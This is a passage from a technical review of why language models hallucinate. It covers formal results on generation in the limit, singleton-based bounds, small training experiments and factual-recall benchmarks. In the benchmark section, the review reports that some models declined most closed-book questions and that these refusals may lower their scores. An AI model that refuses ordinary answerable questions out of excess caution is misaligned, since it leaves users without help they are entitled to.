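Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination even if the model continues to innovate. For a model that searches a database, they propose treating the database as part of the training data. The combined system can still hallucinate if it goes beyond both the database and the original training data.

### Validity and breadth

The innovation bound assumes that the training data gives no clue about which unseen statements are true. Research on language generation in the limit drops this assumption and examines what an algorithm can learn from valid examples given unlimited time.

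In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe the problem as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of valid strings, and could stand for all true statements of some kind. An adversary secretly picks a language from a finite or infinite list that the algorithm knows, then reveals its strings one at a time, eventually showing every one. After each example, the algorithm must output a string that the adversary hasn't shown yet. It succeeds if all its outputs are valid from some point on, but nobody tells it which outputs are valid.

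Gold and Angluin showed that for most lists of interest, no algorithm can reliably identify the language from such examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan later proved that an algorithm can still succeed at generation for every list.

A small example shows why generation is easier. Suppose the strings are whole numbers, and the language contains either all whole numbers or all those from some lowest value upward. If the lowest number seen so far is −5, the language could start at −5, −6 or −1,000, or have no lowest value. But every number above −5 must be valid, so the algorithm can produce new ones forever.

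This caution reduces breadth, which is how much of the language the algorithm can produce. If the language has no lowest value, an algorithm that never goes below the lowest number it has seen always leaves out infinitely many valid numbers. If the algorithm includes lower numbers and the language starts at −5, it hallucinates.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm is similarly cautious. It works through a chain of candidate languages, each contained in the one before, and moves to narrower candidates as it receives more examples. Once it reaches a candidate that lies within the true language, all its outputs are valid, but they may cover only a tiny part of that language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether every successful algorithm must lose breadth in this way.

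Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, replaced the adversary with random samples, which is closer to how developers train models. They set two requirements. As the number of samples grows, the probability that the trained model can produce anything invalid must approach zero, and the probability that it can produce every unseen valid string must approach one. They proved that no model in a large class can meet both requirements if no algorithm can identify the languages on the list from examples. Without the second requirement, the probability of error can fall exponentially.

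The proof shows that a model with both properties could be used to identify the language. If the model can produce exactly the valid unseen strings, you can test whether a new string is valid by checking whether the model could produce it. Unlike examples alone, this test also shows which strings are invalid, and that is enough to identify the language.

The argument requires a procedure for deciding whether the model can produce a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that such a procedure exists for any model that generates text one token at a time with finite computation per token. Their result covers today's language models, including those that use tools such as a code interpreter.

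*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) reached a similar negative result with a slightly different definition of breadth. A follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), found the conflict between validity and breadth under all the formal definitions in these two papers. Even letting the model miss a finite number of valid strings doesn't remove the conflict if its set of possible outputs must eventually stop changing.

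Under these strict definitions, a model fails the validity requirement if it gives any invalid string a positive probability, however small. Ordinary language models give some probability to every sequence of tokens, so they all fail unless a developer blocks unlikely sequences. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how often a model hallucinates.

Less strict measures of breadth give a more favorable result. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) follows recent work that measures breadth by density, roughly the share of the language that an algorithm produces. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that eventually produces only valid outputs and achieves a density of one half for every list of languages. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal the other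 half before the algorithm gets to it.

This is compatible with the negative results because density is measured over everything the algorithm ever outputs, while the stricter definitions require that at some point it can produce every unseen valid string. In the whole-number example, a cautious algorithm can never produce all the negative numbers at once. But if the adversary keeps revealing lower numbers, the algorithm can keep filling the gaps between them, and its total output can make up a large share of the language.

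Panigrahi and colleagues also allowed algorithms to keep making errors forever, as long as the long-run share of errors stays below some limit. This share can approach zero even if the errors never stop. For example, an algorithm that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 errors in its first million steps and 10,000 in its first hundred million, so its error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%.

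They found that for some collections of languages, an algorithm must keep making errors forever, although its error rate can approach zero. For every positive error rate, there is also a collection on which an algorithm can achieve that rate but no lower. For some collections, an adversary can prevent an algorithm from ever producing a valid string.

Allowing an algorithm to make more errors doesn't necessarily let it cover more of a language. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a collection of languages for which an algorithm can eventually stop making errors, but its outputs make up a vanishing share of the language. No algorithm can guarantee a larger share for that collection, even if it hallucinates all the time.

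However, all these results about unavoidable error rates concern collections of languages too large to arrange in a list, even an infinite one. The languages that computer programs can define fit in a list, because each program is a finite piece of text. These theorems therefore don't predict chatbots' error rates.

A more useful result for developers concerns negative examples, which are strings marked as invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that an algorithm given both valid and negative examples can achieve validity and breadth together for every list of languages. In the whole-number example, an algorithm that has seen −5 could identify exactly where the language starts once it learns that −6 is invalid. The researchers suggest that feedback in post-training could help models in the same way. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't estimate how much feedback a model would need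 in practice, and learning that one invented birthday is wrong reveals little about anyone else's.

### Errors that any program must make

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the broadest claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a model as a computer program that gives an output for every input, and assume that each input has one correct output. They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, it gives the wrong output for at least one input.

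Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor introduced in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The argument lists all the models in some set, at every stage of training, and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answers so that every model gets at least one question wrong. The table shows the start of such a list, with numbers as answers.

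| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 answers | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Model 1 answers | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 2 answers | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Correct answers that make each model wrong at least once | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Correct answers that make each model wrong infinitely often | 8 | 5 | 10 |

In the fourth row, the correct answer to question 0 is one more than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 is one more than model 1's answer, and so on, so each model gets at least one question wrong. In the last row, the correct answer to question n is one more than the largest answer that models 0 to n give to it. Model 2 is therefore wrong on question 2 and every later question.

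Xu and colleagues apply this argument to any set of models that a program can list, which includes all models that run in polynomial time. For any single model, there is a computable set of correct answers that the model fails to match on infinitely many questions. They conclude that no amount of training, prompting or self-checking can eliminate hallucination.

The argument's weakness is that the correct answers are constructed to contradict the models. It proves that for each model there is some possible set of correct answers that the model gets wrong, but real birthdays don't depend on a model's output. To show that a model must fail on a real task, we need a separate reason why it can't do that task.

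Xu and colleagues do give such reasons for some tasks. One example is listing every string of 50 letters that uses only *a* and *b*. There are about 10¹⁵ of them, so a model with a realistic time limit can't finish. Their list also includes some logic problems that no program can solve in general. These are real limits on what models can compute, but they have nothing to do with rare facts, and the researchers acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain errors on problems within a model's abilities.

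*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts the diagonal argument and strengthens it. The paper constructs a single set of correct answers that every possible language model gets wrong infinitely often. No computer can calculate those answers, because a program that did would itself be a model that never hallucinates. But Suzuki and colleagues argue that the number of questions a model gets wrong matters less than the probability that someone asks one of them.

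An infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, with each question half as likely as the one before. A model that answers only the first twenty questions correctly gets infinitely many questions wrong, but it gives a wrong answer only about once in every million times it is asked something.

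To prove that a model can always reach such a low error rate, Suzuki and colleagues use an algorithm called Rote Memorizer. It stores every question in its training data with the correct answer, and returns an empty string for any other question. If the training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions and all their answers are correct, the probability that a user asks a question it hasn't stored approaches zero as the training data grows.

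The amount of data needed can be enormous. Suppose that questions use only 26 letters and a space, and that 99.5% of them have at most ten characters. To guarantee an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence, the formula in the proof requires about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ training examples, roughly ten million times the number of tokens in the OLMo 2 corpus. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about the structure of language, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the data it needs. They don't claim that real models need this much data. They argue that where hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must lie in the data or the algorithm, not in the diagonal argument.

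Suzuki and colleagues' result is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's theorem. The probability that Rote Memorizer is asked a question it hasn't stored is a missing mass, which approaches zero for any fixed source as the training data grows. Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns the missing mass that remains at a given amount of data. Suzuki and colleagues set the theorem aside as a result about training data whose distribution differs from that of the real world, which is misleading because the theorem's training documents are drawn at random from the source itself.

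However, the source may not stay fixed. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that results like Suzuki and colleagues' depend on a closed world, where the training distribution adequately represents the situations the model will meet. In an open world, no finite amount of past data can guarantee correct answers about the future. This is a fair objection to the claim that hallucination becomes negligible, since a model can't have memorized the result of a match played after its training ended. But the model could still avoid a false answer by declining to answer.

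### A lookup table that abstains

Kalai and colleagues use a simple counterexample to reject the general claim that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. The program looks up the answers to stored questions, such as what gold's chemical symbol is, works out sums like 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates as long as the database contains no errors.

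The theorems can all be correct because each has a requirement that the program fails to meet.

| Result | Requirement that the program fails | What a model loses by failing it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration theorem | Its outputs must match the frequencies in the source | Accuracy as a predictor of ordinary text |
| Innovation bound | It must invent arbitrary statements | The ability to guess arbitrary facts it hasn't seen |
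| Breadth theorem | It must be able to produce every unseen valid string | Most of the things it could truthfully say |
| Diagonal argument | It must give the one correct output for every input | Answers to questions outside its database and calculator |

The program is badly calibrated because it says "I don't know" far more often than ordinary writers do. Kalai and colleagues' formula implies that any model without errors must be miscalibrated when falsehoods greatly outnumber facts and are hard to tell from them. They therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, since pretraining pushes these toward calibration. Even base models may be an exception if the training source has no missing mass, because a model could in principle match that source perfectly.

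The calculator can produce a correct sum that isn't in the training data, so the program innovates. But unseen sums are not all equally likely to be true, which violates the other main assumption of the innovation bound. Without the calculator, a program that only repeats answers from its training data has an innovation rate of zero, provided that the training data also contains "I don't know". Otherwise, the framework would count that answer as a hallucination.

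Kalavasis and colleagues give a similar example of a model that avoids errors by giving up breadth, one that outputs only "I am a language model". It would also fail the more basic requirement of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, that an algorithm keep producing valid strings the adversary hasn't shown.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refuses every question never hallucinates. But they say that once a model answers a question outside its training data, it hallucinates in some formal world, however many other questions it refuses. For the program with a calculator, this could be a world where 3 + 8 isn't 11. The theorem allows such a world because it doesn't restrict what the correct answers are, but nobody would call the calculator's answer a hallucination.

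How much a model loses by abstaining depends on the kind of fact. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with 200 birthdays missing from the training data, guessing all 200 would produce, on average, about 0.5 correct answers and more than 199 wrong ones, so abstaining on arbitrary facts like these loses almost nothing. But when facts are partly predictable, such as a person's native language given their birthplace, abstaining could discard many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

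The program also needs its questions in a fixed form. Someone who asks which letters stand for gold in the periodic table would get "I don't know", even though the answer is in the database. To be useful in conversation, an assistant has to recognize the same question in different words, and it can make mistakes. For example, it might match a question about an obscure novel to a bestseller with the same title.

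## Tests of the singleton bound in trained models

Experiments can show whether a model's hallucination rate comes close to the guaranteed minimum, and whether the rate changes as expected when researchers change the number of singletons or the model's calibration. They can't refute the bound itself, because Kalai and Vempala proved it. A full test requires knowing every true statement, its frequency in the source and the probability the model gives it, so the closest tests use small artificial sources.

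### Movie facts with chosen frequencies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, took 20,000 movie facts from IMDb. Each fact lists an actor, costar, film, director, genre and year. The researchers sampled the number of copies of each fact from a chosen probability distribution, then picked 5,000 training examples at random from the expanded list.

They trained bigram models, which predict each entry from the one before it by counting how often the two appeared together. Each model then generated 5,000 rows. Any row not among the 20,000 true ones counted as a hallucination.

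The researchers controlled the singleton rate by varying how unevenly facts were repeated in the training data. They mostly used a Pareto distribution, where one parameter sets how much the most common facts dominate. About 80% of the training examples were singletons when the frequencies were fairly equal, and almost none were when a few facts dominated.

They grouped statements by the probability the model gave them (0.9 to 1, 0.81 to 0.9, 0.729 to 0.81 and so on), then measured miscalibration as Kalai and Vempala define it. They could do this because they had set the source frequencies themselves.

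As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 80%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 45%, staying well below the singleton rate. The bound allows this gap if the model is miscalibrated, and miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns treat the bound as an approximation, ignoring margins of error that they call negligible for large training sets. But with only 5,000 examples, the sampling margin at 99% confidence is 8.8 percentage points. At the top of the range, the bound therefore requires a miscalibration of at least 0.80 − 0.45 − 0.088, or about 0.26. A singleton rate of 80% would poorly predict this model's error rate.

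The researchers also tried Gaussian and Poisson distributions, which make most facts about equally common. The singleton rate then stayed between 70% and 90%, and its correlation with hallucination was much weaker. The narrow range follows mainly from the size of the training set. With 5,000 examples drawn from 20,000 equally common facts, the expected singleton rate is e^(−0.25), or 78%. With 40,000 examples, it would be about 14%.

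### Errors from mixing up known facts

The theorem concerns facts missing from the training data, but a bigram model can also produce falsehoods from facts the data contains. *Arrival* (2016) and *Dune: Part Two* (2024) are both science fiction films by Denis Villeneuve. If a bigram model is trained on one row about each, both years follow the same director and genre in its training data, so it gives *Arrival* the wrong year half the time.

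If the source contained only the facts about these two films, there would be no missing mass, yet the model would hallucinate 50% of the time. It would also be perfectly calibrated by the measure above, because it gives the two correct rows and the two mixed-up rows the same probability.

In the movie experiment, a training set dominated by a few facts has fewer singletons, but also fewer distinct films for the model to mix up. Hallucination could fall for either reason, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Miao and Kearns found that models with a longer memory than bigram models generally hallucinated less, which suggests that mix-ups caused some of the errors.

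They also tested Gemini, Google's language model, without training it. They put more than 1,000 invented statements in the prompt, had Gemini generate its own statements, and repeated this 100 times at each setting. With Pareto frequencies, hallucination rose as the singleton rate went from 10% to 90%. With Gaussian frequencies, which again kept the singleton rate between 70% and 90%, they found no relationship.

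Each invented statement ended in a random string with about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so Gemini could not realistically compose a new true statement. The test therefore measured how often Gemini made up a statement instead of copying one from the prompt, which is close to Das and Srivastava's innovation rate. The result suggests that a large model makes up more statements when its examples rarely repeat, but these examples were in the prompt, so the test provides little evidence about facts learned in training.

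### Repeating selected examples

In the formula, more miscalibration lowers the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate. Miao and Kearns tested whether adding miscalibration also lowers the actual rate. They picked some of the 5,000 training examples, counted each a second time, and rescaled the model's probabilities. They still calculated the singleton rate from the original examples, so it stayed the same.

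Repeating the first 312 examples raised miscalibration sharply, and it stayed high with further repetition. Hallucination fell by up to half, with the largest reductions where the singleton rate was high. But repeating all 5,000 examples returned both measures to their starting values, because doubling every count leaves the proportions unchanged.

The two Villeneuve films show how this works. The table gives the percentage of the model's output in each category, assuming that the source mentions both films equally often.

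| Training rows | Correct rows about *Dune* | Correct rows about *Arrival* | Mixed-up rows | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each film | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Two for *Dune*, one for *Arrival* | 44% | 11% | 44% | 0.44 |
| Eleven for *Dune*, one for *Arrival* | 84% | 1% | 15% | 0.49 |
| Two for each film | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |

Repeating the *Dune* row makes the model more likely to start with *Dune* and, once it has started, more likely to finish correctly. The model now rarely mentions *Arrival* and usually gets it wrong when it does. If asked about *Arrival*, it would give worse answers than before, even though its overall error rate has fallen.

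In the 2026 revision of their paper, Miao and Kearns report that hallucination on structured biographical facts fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy. They recommend repeating a small, selected set of examples in the last stage of fine-tuning. They also replace the miscalibration term with one based on KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which does not require knowing the true frequencies in the source. This makes the formula easier to use, but a good fit to it would not confirm the original bound.

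They warn that the model may bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. They compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. They also leave open whether repetition would make a model worse at systematic facts, such as 17 + 38 = 55, by leading it to memorize examples instead of learning the rule.

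In a partial replication, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found a weaker effect (*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*). They trained bigram models on 200 examples about people, foods and places, drawn from 2,000 true statements among 25,000 possible ones. Adding ten copies of selected examples reduced hallucination only modestly, and adding more examples didn't always help. The experiment was far from the theorem's conditions, with fewer than 12 falsehoods per fact and a sampling margin of 44 percentage points for 200 examples at 99% confidence.

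Ramesh and colleagues also made the model less accurate about frequencies by adding random noise to its counts, and hallucination rose as they added more. Repetition and noise both move a model away from the frequencies in its source, but repetition strengthens connections between entries that belong together, while noise gives some probability to combinations absent from its training data.

GPT-J showed a similar pattern when fine-tuned with differential privacy, a method that limits the influence of each training example and adds noise during training. The model spread its probability over more possible next tokens. In the articles it wrote about AI topics, the share of claims that matched Wikipedia fell from 37.7% without differential privacy to 31.6% under the stricter of two settings. Miscalibration alone therefore isn't a remedy for hallucination, which agrees with Das and Srivastava's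 bound.

### Removing duplicates from corpora

Miao and Kearns argue, based on their results, that developers should reconsider aggressively removing duplicates from training data. They want developers to put selected duplicates back during post-training, not to stop cleaning web text.

The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence that removing duplicates from training data improves generalization and reduces verbatim memorization. In one study it covers, attacks designed to extract private information were much less successful against models retrained on text without repeated sequences.

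The effect of removing duplicates on general performance varies. *FineWeb2* (2025) compared models trained on 350 billion tokens from a multilingual web corpus before and after duplicates were removed. Removal usually helped, but the size of the benefit varied widely by language. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open 65-billion-parameter model, cites an earlier study of the FineWeb corpus in which removing duplicates across the whole corpus gave worse results than removing them within each part separately. The FineWeb researchers suspected that removal across the whole corpus discarded more of the high-quality documents. People often repost good articles on other sites, which creates duplicates.

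In the movie experiment, every repeated example was true. Leaving all web duplicates in place would be a different intervention, because it would repeat whatever people happened to copy, including false stories and boilerplate that can appear millions of times.

Removing duplicates also need not remove separate mentions of the same fact. The FineWeb2 pipeline uses a method called MinHash, which finds documents that share many five-word sequences. It computes 14 groups of eight hash values for each document and treats two documents as duplicates if they agree on every value in at least one group. If *s* is the share of their distinct five-word sequences that two documents have in common, the probability of a match is

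1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

The probability that deduplication detects two documents as duplicates is above 99.9% when they share 90% of their sequences, 77% when they share 75%, and about 5% when they share half. Two articles by different people about the same politician would usually share very few sequences, so both would remain in the corpus.

Those separate articles are also more useful for learning than exact copies. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, varied wordings helped a model answer questions far more than repetition did. However, *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) argues that varied wording becomes less useful as models improve. It reports that documents with the same meaning adjust a capable model's parameters in the same way, so they act as duplicates even when their wording differs. These duplicates also become much more common as a corpus grows.

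### When some unseen statements are likely to be true

A model that only repeats its training data can't produce any truth that the data lacks. This limitation looks negligible under Kalai and Vempala's regularity assumption, which treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption for some statements. In chemistry, for example, known compounds make some untested formulas much more plausible than others. The researchers divide unseen statements into a frontier of plausible candidates and a much larger set of arbitrary ones. Given the training data, each candidate on the frontier is true with a probability between α and β. They call an unseen true statement a discovery.

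Suppose that a model picks candidates whose average probability of being true is γ. It can expect γ discoveries and 1 − γ false statements for each candidate it generates. Since γ lies between α and β, the expected number of discoveries per false statement on the frontier satisfies

α/(1 − α) ≤ discoveries / false statements ≤ β/(1 − β).

| Probability that a candidate is true | Expected discoveries per false statement |
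|---|---|
| 1/365 (a guess at a birthday) | 1 to 364 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 |

The birthday row shows why the original theorem predicts so many errors on arbitrary facts. At the other extreme, candidates with a 90% chance of being true produce few errors, but they are close to what people already know.

The singleton rate determines how many unseen statements a calibrated model generates. If the model is perfectly calibrated and the margins of error are negligible, Uzunoglu and colleagues show that

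α(1 − ρ) × MF ≤ expected share of discoveries ≤ β × MF,

where MF is the singleton rate and ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. Suppose that the singleton rate is 20%, α is 0.1, β is 0.5 and ρ is 0.4. Between 1.2% and 10% of the model's output would then be discoveries, and the rest of the unseen 20% would be false. Miscalibration widens this range by lowering the minimum and raising the maximum.

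The proof also requires that the model never gives a frontier candidate about the same probability as a statement from its training data. This condition is strong, because a good model might well give a very plausible new compound as high a probability as a rare known one. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate, so the formula can't yet predict a discovery rate.

### Experiments with materials and DNA

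Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials task, each model received a set of chemical elements, some required properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed. It then had to name the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project database. The test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy, after both models' knowledge cutoffs.

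In the DNA task, a model received a sequence of 200 bases and had to propose the single edit that would produce given changes in gene-regulating activity in three types of human cell. The answers came from laboratory measurements released in October 2024, and the researchers held out a random part of the data for testing.

The researchers built training sets in which the share of singletons ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The models trained first on 10,000 materials examples or 20,000 DNA examples, then on 4,000 more with written reasoning from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The size of the training sets did not vary with the singleton rate, and the models saw each example once.

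In both tasks, discoveries rose steadily with the singleton rate, for both models and after both stages of training. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b found the right formula in at least one of 16 attempts, with standard errors.

| Input | No singletons | 50% singletons | 100% singletons | Gain from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the crystal structure | 21.3 ± 0.7% | 22.5 ± 0.7% | 27.8 ± 0.8% | 6.5 ± 1.1 points |
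| Without it | 13.9 ± 1.3% | 15.3 ± 1.5% | 20.6 ± 1.2% | 6.7 ± 1.8 points |

The gain is clear, but most of it came above 50% singletons. Between 0% and 50%, the difference is barely larger than its standard error. The bounds are linear in the singleton rate, so they allow this uneven gain but don't explain it. Giving gpt-oss-20b more reasoning effort raised the number of discoveries but didn't remove the trend.

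The link to the theorem is weaker than the consistent results suggest, because the researchers changed what counts as a singleton. In the materials task, a singleton is a set of elements that appears in only one training example. Water and hydrogen peroxide would count as the same set, because both are made of hydrogen and oxygen. In the DNA task, a singleton is a sequence that shares no more than 150 of its 200 bases with any other training sequence. Kalai and Vempala instead count complete statements. If few examples were identical, nearly every example in all the training sets may have been a singleton by their definition.

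The researchers also chose the examples to reach a target singleton rate. The Good–Turing estimate requires a random sample from the source, so the chosen rate doesn't measure how much of the Materials Project was missing from them. The experiments show that training on more varied examples helped the models find new answers, but they don't test the missing-mass argument.

Uzunoglu and colleagues checked whether variety alone explains the result. They built training sets of 10,000 examples that all covered 5,000 sets of elements, and raised the singleton rate from 0 to 40%. Discoveries still increased. However, keeping the number of sets constant concentrated the other examples in fewer sets. Every set had two examples when there were no singletons, but at 40%, 4,000 sets had one example each and the other 1,000 had six. A model could have learned more from seeing six formulas with the same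 elements, so the gain may not have come from the singletons.

Another experiment fits the theory poorly. When the researchers mixed 4,000 materials examples with 4,000 DNA examples, discoveries of materials generally rose with the singleton rate of the DNA data, but rare DNA sequences provide no information about how many materials are missing from a database. More varied training text may just make a model less likely to repeat itself.

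### Whether singletons are only harmful

Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that singletons also indicate how much remains to be found, so a corpus with many of them isn't necessarily bad. On held-out materials from the same database copy as the training data, a higher singleton rate led gpt-oss-20b to generate more formulas it hadn't seen. Discoveries and false answers both increased, as the exchange rate predicts.

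On the newer materials, false answers became less common as the singleton rate rose. Between 98% and 99% of the model's answers were already absent from its training data, so this share could hardly grow, and discoveries replaced some of the errors. The researchers attribute the difference to a change in the data, since the newer materials contain a very different mix of elements.

The effect of repetition also depends on what researchers count. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b three or five times on the second set of materials examples instead of once, discoveries no longer rose with the singleton rate. Extra passes helped when there were few singletons and hurt when there were many. Miscalibration also increased with the singleton rate after repeated training, but the researchers measured it by comparing the model's consistency across 16 answers with its accuracy, which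 is not the theorem's measure.

Miao and Kearns counted only errors, so a model that repeated known facts scored better. A chemist looking for new materials might accept nine false candidates for each correct one if testing them is cheap. The case against guessing a stranger's birthday still holds, but it doesn't extend to subjects where known examples make some unseen statements plausible.

### From small models to large ones

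Small experiments can reveal mechanisms that would be invisible in a commercial model. With a bigram model, researchers can calculate every probability and check every output against a complete list of facts. Small experiments can also disprove general claims, as the noise experiment did when it showed that miscalibration does not always reduce hallucination.

These experiments are much less informative about rates. A bigram model confuses two films because it uses only the previous entry, whereas a large language model can use the whole row. The large model has other problems, such as forgetting a fact between mentions or failing to retrieve it when a question is worded differently. The 45% hallucination rate in the movie experiment depends on the weaknesses of bigram models as well as on the singleton rate, so there is no reason to expect the same rate in a larger model.

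Fine-tuning experiments use larger models, but their results are harder to interpret. Uzunoglu and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning and hallucinate more once they have learned them. The theorem does not cover this effect. Fine-tuning a model on many unfamiliar facts could therefore increase hallucination for a reason unrelated to missing mass.

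A more direct test would add invented facts to a pretraining corpus, train several models that differ only in how many of these facts are singletons, and sample statements from each base model. The researchers would know which invented facts they had left out, so they could measure the missing mass as well as estimate it. It would still be difficult to measure calibration over statements rather than tokens.

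### Counting singletons in a web corpus

Neither Miao and Kearns nor Uzunoglu and colleagues report a singleton rate for a real web corpus. Without that rate, nobody can calculate the bound for an actual language model, even for a single kind of fact. Uzunoglu and colleagues leave it to future work to track the rate from pretraining through later training stages.

Paraphrase is the most serious obstacle, because a counting program that fails to match two wordings of the same fact records two false singletons. Suppose 1,000 mentions consist of 100 singletons and 450 facts with two mentions each, so the true singleton rate is 10%. If the program misses one in ten of the matching pairs, it adds 90 false singletons, and the measured rate rises to 19%. False matches lower the measured rate by making true singletons look like repeated facts.

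Real documents also contain many facts, while the theorem allows at most one of the relevant kind in each. Dividing the number of facts that appear in exactly one document by the number of documents still gives a good estimate of how many new facts the next document would contain, as long as the documents are independent. The estimate is less precise, though, because facts on the same page tend to be rare together. Proving a minimum hallucination rate for such documents would require a new proof.

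Duplicates make it hard to decide what counts as a separate mention. If forty news sites publish the same press release, the model is exposed to its contents forty times, but only one person decided to write them down. Counting all forty copies makes the singleton rate underestimate what the corpus is missing, while removing every repeated statement makes it overestimate. The right count depends on which mentions are independent, and the text alone often doesn't show that.

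The computing required is less of a barrier. A thousand high-end graphics processors would take about six weeks to process a corpus of four trillion tokens at the speed Gottesman and colleagues reported for identifying the people, places and things in Wikipedia text. It would be sensible to start with a narrow kind of fact, such as birth dates. They have a few common formats and a single correct value, and a program can check whether the date and the name appear in the same sentence.

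## What deployed models do with rare facts

Researchers can test a deployed assistant by asking it about obscure facts and counting its wrong answers. These tests show what current models do when they can't recall a fact, but they seldom show that rarity caused an error, because test makers usually pick facts that seem obscure without counting how often those facts appear in a corpus.

### Short questions without a search tool

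A closed-book test gives the model no documents and no search tool. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) introduced one with 1,000 short questions, a cleaned-up selection from OpenAI's SimpleQA. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and *i* the share that it answers wrongly, its accuracy on attempted questions is *c*/(*c* + *i*). The official score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of this accuracy and *c*, which simplifies to

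F1 = 2*c*/(1 + *c* + *i*).

Abstaining therefore scores only slightly better than answering wrongly. Answering one more question raises F1 on average if the chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 in September 2025, at 55.6%, so any guess with more than about a 28% chance of being right would have raised its score on average.

Epoch AI, a research institute, runs the same questions itself, and its *SimpleQA Verified* page reports only the share of correct answers. Since August 2026, Epoch has added a prompt to each question that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a best guess. When models saw only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the models Epoch retested, the new prompt reduced the average rate of declining from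 15% to under 1%.

This is strong evidence that assistants differ in caution as well as in knowledge, and that a few sentences in the prompt can remove most of the caution. It also supports Li's suspicion that refusals lower the scores of some Claude models. However, with the new prompt, the test no longer measures what a model does when it is free to abstain.

The highest score that Epoch AI lists is 94%, compared with 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the questions may soon be too easy to separate the best models. OpenAI selected the questions because they were difficult for GPT-4, and Google later kept some partly because they were difficult for newer models too, so they are not a sample of rare facts. Epoch also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on the benchmark's data. Every published copy of a question and its answer adds a mention of the fact to the web, so including a rare fact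 in a test can make it less rare.

### High accuracy with many wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) penalizes wrong answers more heavily. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One asks for the energy content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident.

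Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined answers. The main score is

100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

and the hallucination rate is

*i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*).

The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions the model didn't answer correctly. A model can therefore recall more facts than any other and still have a high hallucination rate, if it usually gives a wrong answer when it can't recall a fact.

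Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has the highest accuracy on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It answered 68% of the questions correctly and scored 46. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered 22% of the questions wrongly. That is about 69% of the questions it failed to answer correctly (22 out of 32).

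The table gives results for five models. Percentages are of all questions, except in the hallucination rate column. The table combines published figures with values calculated from the formulas, so some entries may be off by a point.

| Model | Leaderboard version | Correct | Wrong | Partially correct or declined | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | first, 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
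| Claude 4.1 Opus | first, 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | first, 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

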